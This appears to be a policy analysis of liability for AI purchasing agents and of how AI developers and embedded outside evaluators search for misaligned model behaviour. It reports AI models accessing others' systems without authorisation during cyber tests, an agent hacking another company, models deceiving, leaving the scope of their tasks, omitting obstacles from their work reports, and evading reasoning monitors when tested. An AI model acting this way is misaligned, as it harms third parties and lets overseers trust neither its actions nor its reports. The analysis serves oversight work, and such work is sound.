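The agent itself is also hard to deter. An employee who exceeds his authority may lose his job, but fines and prison sentences don't deter software that doesn't value money or freedom. The law therefore has to put pressure on the people and companies behind the agent. Kolt warns against copying a rule from the law on human agents, under which a principal who has less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for what the agent does. If that rule applied to AI agents, a hotel company could escape liability by not supervising its agent at all.

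Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The first criterion is close to the least-cost avoider. The second is similar to Spier and Van Loo's point that liability has little effect on someone who can't pay. The hotel company and the developer meet both criteria, while the sellers meet neither.

### What the sellers could claim

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more optimistic about existing law. Herbosch argues that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, has dealt before with problems similar to those posed by unpredictable, opaque AI systems. Many scholars think these systems need a new liability regime. But patients, for example, often can't prove that better treatment would have cured them, and some courts compensate them for the lost chance of a cure. The law also generally requires only that the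 kind of harm was foreseeable, even if an AI system's exact mistake was not.

Herbosch's economic argument supports the sellers. Making victims bear a loss can be useful if it leads them to take more care, but people who don't know they are dealing with an AI system can't protect themselves from it. The developer and the deployer should therefore share liability. The deployer's duty should grow with what it knows, so a deployer that has received clear warnings about its agent's limits should have to supervise it more closely. This also gives developers a reason to provide warnings.

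The sellers would struggle to win compensation because they lost only money. Courts sometimes refuse compensation for purely financial losses under negligence law, and consistently refuse it under product liability law. A seller could have sued for the damage if the agent had driven a van into their shop, but a claim against the developer for unpaid napkins would probably fail. Herbosch recognises this limit, but it is a major one for purchasing agents because nearly all the harm they do is financial.

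Contract law gives the sellers a better claim, against the hotel company. A court may hold a company to orders that its agent appeared to have authority to place. But a claim for $300 is hardly worth pursuing, and a company that knows this may refuse to pay even when it would lose in court.

The marketplace could solve this problem without a lawsuit. It could require any company that uses a purchasing agent to leave a deposit, and compensate sellers from it when the company cancels an order after work has begun. Under a similar arrangement, British bank customers already get their money back without having to prove which company was at fault. A deposit would also make the hotel company care about all 300 orders, even though each seller's loss is small.

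### Identifiers and logs

Several proposals would make it easier to find out what an agent has done. Kolt describes one that would use identifiers to show that an AI agent is involved in an activity, monitor the agent continuously, and log what it does.

An identifier that only marks an order as placed by an AI agent would not help sellers much, because most orders from agents are good. Sellers would have to refuse all agent orders or carry on as before. A more useful identifier would also include the name of the company behind the agent, how much the agent may spend and with whom. The seller's software could check the order against these limits automatically, which would replace a ten-minute phone call. This check would not catch an order that is within the limits but that the company never wanted.

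Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most of the 30 agents did not even disclose to outsiders by default that they were AI. Companies may have changed this since, but a seller who receives an order today can't assume that a person placed it.

Logs help mainly after the harm has happened. Software can record every step an agent takes, which makes agents easier to investigate than employees who may not remember what they did. If the hotel company's log shows that the agent never received the approved list, the company made the mistake. If the agent received the list and ignored it, the developer bears more of the responsibility. Kolt notes that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately reflect how it reached its decision, so that reasoning is weaker evidence than the agent's actions.

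Herbosch suggests treating logging as part of the care developers and deployers owe. Courts may already do so to some extent, because a company without records will struggle to show that it was careful. The EU considered shifting the burden of proof to AI companies, which would have given them a strong reason to keep good logs, but it dropped the proposal. The EU's AI Act does require logging for systems it classifies as high-risk, which probably don't include an agent that buys napkins.

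A log can also harm people. The hotel's log would reveal its prices, suppliers and plans, and perhaps what individual guests had asked for. As with scans of private messages, that loss of privacy counts towards the cost of the search. The deployer could reduce the loss by keeping the log itself, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, and disclosing only the entries about a disputed order. The developer would then see less of what happens across its customers, which matters more for detecting deliberate fraud than for finding an honest company's mistakes.

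### Stopping the order in time

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, argues for automated systems that track an agent as it works and stop it or alert a person if something looks wrong. The need for such a system depends on how much harm an action can do, whether anyone can undo it, and how much freedom the agent has. The report classifies financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible, and an order to a small seller usually involves both.

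The main drawback of monitoring is its cost, which can be comparable to the already high cost of running the agents. A monitor also has to raise enough alarms to catch serious failures without overwhelming the people who have to respond.

At an error rate of 0.5%, 50 of the hotel's 10,000 monthly orders are unauthorised. Suppose a monitor flags 45 of them but also flags 199 good orders, or 2% of the rest. Only 18% of its flags would be correct.

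| | Manager reviews every order | Manager reviews only flagged orders |
|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed | 10,000 | 244 |
| Cost of review, at $2 each | $20,000 | $488 |
| Cost of monitor | none | $5,000 |
| Unauthorised orders stopped | 40 | 36 |
| Losses avoided, at $320 each | $12,800 | $11,520 |

Reviewing every order costs more than it saves. Reviewing only the flagged orders saves about $6,000 a month, even though more than four in five flags are false alarms and the monitor costs as much as running the agent (assumed to be $5,000). A false alarm delays a soap delivery by a few hours, which is much less serious than a false accusation about abuse images. Detection also changes the lesson from De Chiara and colleagues' model, because a cheaper way to check makes operator liability useful at error rates where a manager alone would have given up.

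Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The two findings are compatible, because a safeguard can exist without public documentation and a deployer can add its own. Anthropic's figures also cover only its own models, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

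Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The share would be much higher for a purchasing agent than for a coding agent, since a purchasing agent's job is to place orders.

### Where the comparison with content breaks down

Nobody could list unauthorised orders in advance the way analysts list the hashes of known abuse images. An order for 500 candles may be right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, after the hotel has cancelled a wedding. Developers can share some signs of deliberate misuse, such as the methods of a known group of attackers, and Anthropic passed on information about the spying operation. For an agent that misreads its instructions, the nearest equivalent to a hash list is a list of what the agent may do. Each deployer has to supply its own, so it can't protect everybody at once as a shared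 hash list can.

Whether an order is wrongful depends on the agent's authority, just as whether an intimate image is wrongful depends on consent. The woman in the deepfake knows whether she consented and, as the victim, has good reason to report it. But the person who knows whether the hotel's agent had authority works for the company that may have to pay, and a company that regrets an expensive purchase could falsely claim that its agent exceeded its instructions. Sellers should therefore be able to rely on an order unless it breaks a limit they could have seen beforehand.

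Removal also does less good here. Deleting a deepfake stops more people from seeing it, but cancelling an order after two weeks doesn't give the seller back her materials or her time. The spying case was worse, because nobody can recall stolen data. The useful time to search is before the action, or shortly after it while somebody can still undo it. The marketplace could hold an agent's first order to any new seller for an hour and tell the company about it, since few hotels need candles so urgently that the delay would matter.

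If the hotel company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't notice a burst of orders or ban an account. The developer can still test the model before releasing it and warn users about its limits. An honest deployer can monitor the model itself, but a fraudster who controls the model can remove every safeguard and delete the logs. Marketplaces and payment services are the closest equivalent to a host for agents, because the fraudster's orders still have to pass through one of them, and they can see those orders whichever model he uses.

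## Developers checking their own models: when the cheapest searcher is under suspicion

An AI company that uses its own models to write code and run experiments is both developer and deployer. It has the models, their instructions and logs, and staff who understand them, so it can search more cheaply than anyone else for misbehaviour such as deceiving users or exceeding instructions.

But the company gains from finding no problems, because a serious one can delay a valuable product. A thorough search for scam adverts similarly cost Meta revenue. When a company says its tests found no problems, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the tests are weak.

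### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment (a model having aims or habits its developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February.

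The argument has eight claims. The most important for this purpose are:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing).
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did try to do catastrophic harm, safeguards would probably stop it.

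The claim about unnoticed misalignment depends on how well Anthropic searched. Anthropic supports the claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers each of these only moderately strong and relies on the combination. That is reasonable if the methods fail for different reasons, but a model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine several of them at once, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, but that review can hardly count as independent.

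### What METR could see and what it concluded

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR therefore checked Anthropic's account of its search and did not search the logs itself. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

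The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

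A simple calculation shows why a clean result from an uncertain search is weak evidence. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden fault. The developer's tests find a share *r* of such faults, with no false alarms, and the developer discloses a share *d* of those it finds. After it announces a clean result, the chance that the model has a fault is

0.1(1 − rd) / (1 − 0.1rd)

If the tests find 90% of faults and the developer always discloses them, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 1.1%. If the tests find only half, the chance is 5.3%. If they find 90% but the developer discloses only half of what it finds, the chance is 5.8%. An outsider therefore learns about as little from a clean result when the developer is biased as when the test is weak. METR's criticism was mostly about *r*, the share of found faults that the developer discloses, which nobody knows.

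METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken over time. A model too limited to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but that argument has to be made again for each more capable model. METR (2026) had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, seven weeks before the review came out.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May. It agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Other evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a no, a small error that seems to have favoured its conclusion.

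### What Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic announced on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

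Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A developer can do such a search far more easily than an outsider, who could not have read even the flagged transcripts without the company's help. But Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing to show its records to METR, so the planned outside review improved the search before METR had checked anything.

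A company can also find an incident and then interpret it too leniently. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later backed away from that letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

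Outside testers sometimes find a problem first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the search itself did the harm. The earlier formula leaves out this kind of harm, which adding searchers can increase even if they work unpaid.

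### When OpenAI's own tests stopped a release

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show that self-checking can slow a developer's work. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing its development of new models after an agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had also delayed a release for a safety review.

Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

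OpenAI gave up a planned product because of what its staff found, which suggests that its tests were not only for show. But the Hugging Face incident had already embarrassed the company, and releasing another badly behaved model might have harmed it more than waiting. The public also hears about tests that stop a release more often than about doubts that a company overrules. The episode shows that a developer will sometimes act on bad news, but we can't infer from it how often this happens.

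OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

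Such omissions matter because the agent's report is often the easiest evidence for a user to get. If an agent summarises a company's accounts without mentioning that it never found the March file, a manager has to redo part of the work to discover the gap.

According to OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An agent may adapt to a search for its misbehaviour, so a better score can reflect better behaviour or a less effective search. A deepfake on a website can't adapt to a host's search, although its uploader may edit it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results even though they make its other scores harder to trust.

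### Letting outsiders check the search

One way to deal with a biased searcher is to let it keep searching while somebody else checks how it searches. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the checkers have to be inside the company, because testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo evaluates AI models for signs of scheming, so it stands to gain from such work. The argument is still sound, because a model can do harm during training or internal use, long before outsiders normally see it.

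Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis.

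These terms are less restrictive than earlier ones. For METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 evaluation, Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off. For the October review, Anthropic had a veto. For the assessments METR published in November, Anthropic could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any conclusion depended on the redacted information.

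OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a different task.

| | Access | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Anthropic can redact sensitive information but has no veto |
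| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and must confirm what its employees said |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from one large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
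| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour | As for METR, and no results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools for analysing the inside of models | Problems that arise during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is unusually open about the conditions it works under. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disagreements can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted report.

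The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of these terms, because it keeps the public from seeing results from the stage at which Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks. The committee will see the results, but it belongs to the organisation being examined.

The rule about employees' statements is easier to defend, because an employee may misremember or speak only for one team. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its conditions and limitations as essential. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can publish the fact if it can establish it independently, and otherwise can say that OpenAI declined.

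Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That seems right, since helping a company debug its training is useful but isn't a check on the company.

### Whether the checkers are independent

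Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that some of those employees also use. According to Gyges, rules for accountants would treat such relationships as conflicts of interest. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

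METR publicly called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which an evaluator that wanted only to please the company would not have done. METR also took no payment for its work inside Anthropic. These facts partly address doubts about its independence, though nobody outside can know what a more distant reviewer would have added.

Staffing is a more serious limit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic on one assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. That is roughly half a year of one person's work, which is manageable for a check but very little for a search. This amount of work can be enough only if the evaluators choose what to sample and the company can't predict their choice.

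Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements with evaluators, so the evaluators' main protection is the embarrassment that doing so would cause.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some details would help malicious users and others, such as how much computing power a model needed, are commercially sensitive. It would rather show these details to evaluators who publish reasoned conclusions. Commercial secrecy may also benefit safety, because publishing a faster way to train models could help competitors build dangerous ones sooner.

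Evaluators can also leak secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator for strong protection before sharing its logs.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, makes the opposing case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that researchers do not yet know how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good. Cotra accepts that some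 redactions are unavoidable.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

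Access to private material still made the public account more accurate. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible but much less informative than "about two" would have been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

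Training methods can stay secret without much loss to the public, but evidence that a monitor failed is different because the developer has an obvious reason to call it confidential. A sensible compromise, which neither developer's arrangement provides for, would be to give the unredacted report to a public authority that can keep secrets and has no stake in the company.

### Duties to report what a developer finds

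Two laws already require developers to send some information to the authorities. One of them, California's SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

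The definition is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries that result from a developer losing control of a model or a thief getting hold of it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic's four incidents would probably not qualify unless they had injured somebody, so the public learned of them because the company chose to publish.

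Since the 15 days begin with discovery, the duty could reward a company for not looking, as knowledge-based liability once did for hosts. Suppose a thorough search costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of finding a fault that delays a release, which would cost the company another $100 million. Searching then costs $7 million on average. If the company doesn't search, any such fault still has a 30% chance of coming to light. Assuming a search would prevent the resulting loss, the company gains from searching only if that loss would exceed about $467 million.

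The $1 million penalty hardly changes this calculation, and a company that never discovers an incident can't break a duty to report it. Embedded evaluators change it much more. If they would expose 80% of the faults the company ignored, searching pays once the loss exceeds $175 million. The evaluators make ignorance less profitable, so they can be useful even if they search no more cheaply than the developer.

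SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, and to regularly send California summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. It also bars materially misleading statements about these risks and protects employees who report serious dangers. A company that stopped looking for these risks would therefore risk breaking its own plan or being exposed by its staff. But each company writes its own plan, so it largely decides how thoroughly to look.

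The EU's AI Act links searching and reporting more directly. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

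A provider that fails to look can thus break the European rules before anyone finds an incident, which removes most of the benefit of not knowing. The remaining weakness is the quality of the search. The AI Office can confirm that a company ran its tests far more easily than it can judge whether those tests would have caught a model that behaves well only when watched. To judge that, it needs people who can examine the logs and choose their own samples, but the evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI work there at the companies' invitation.
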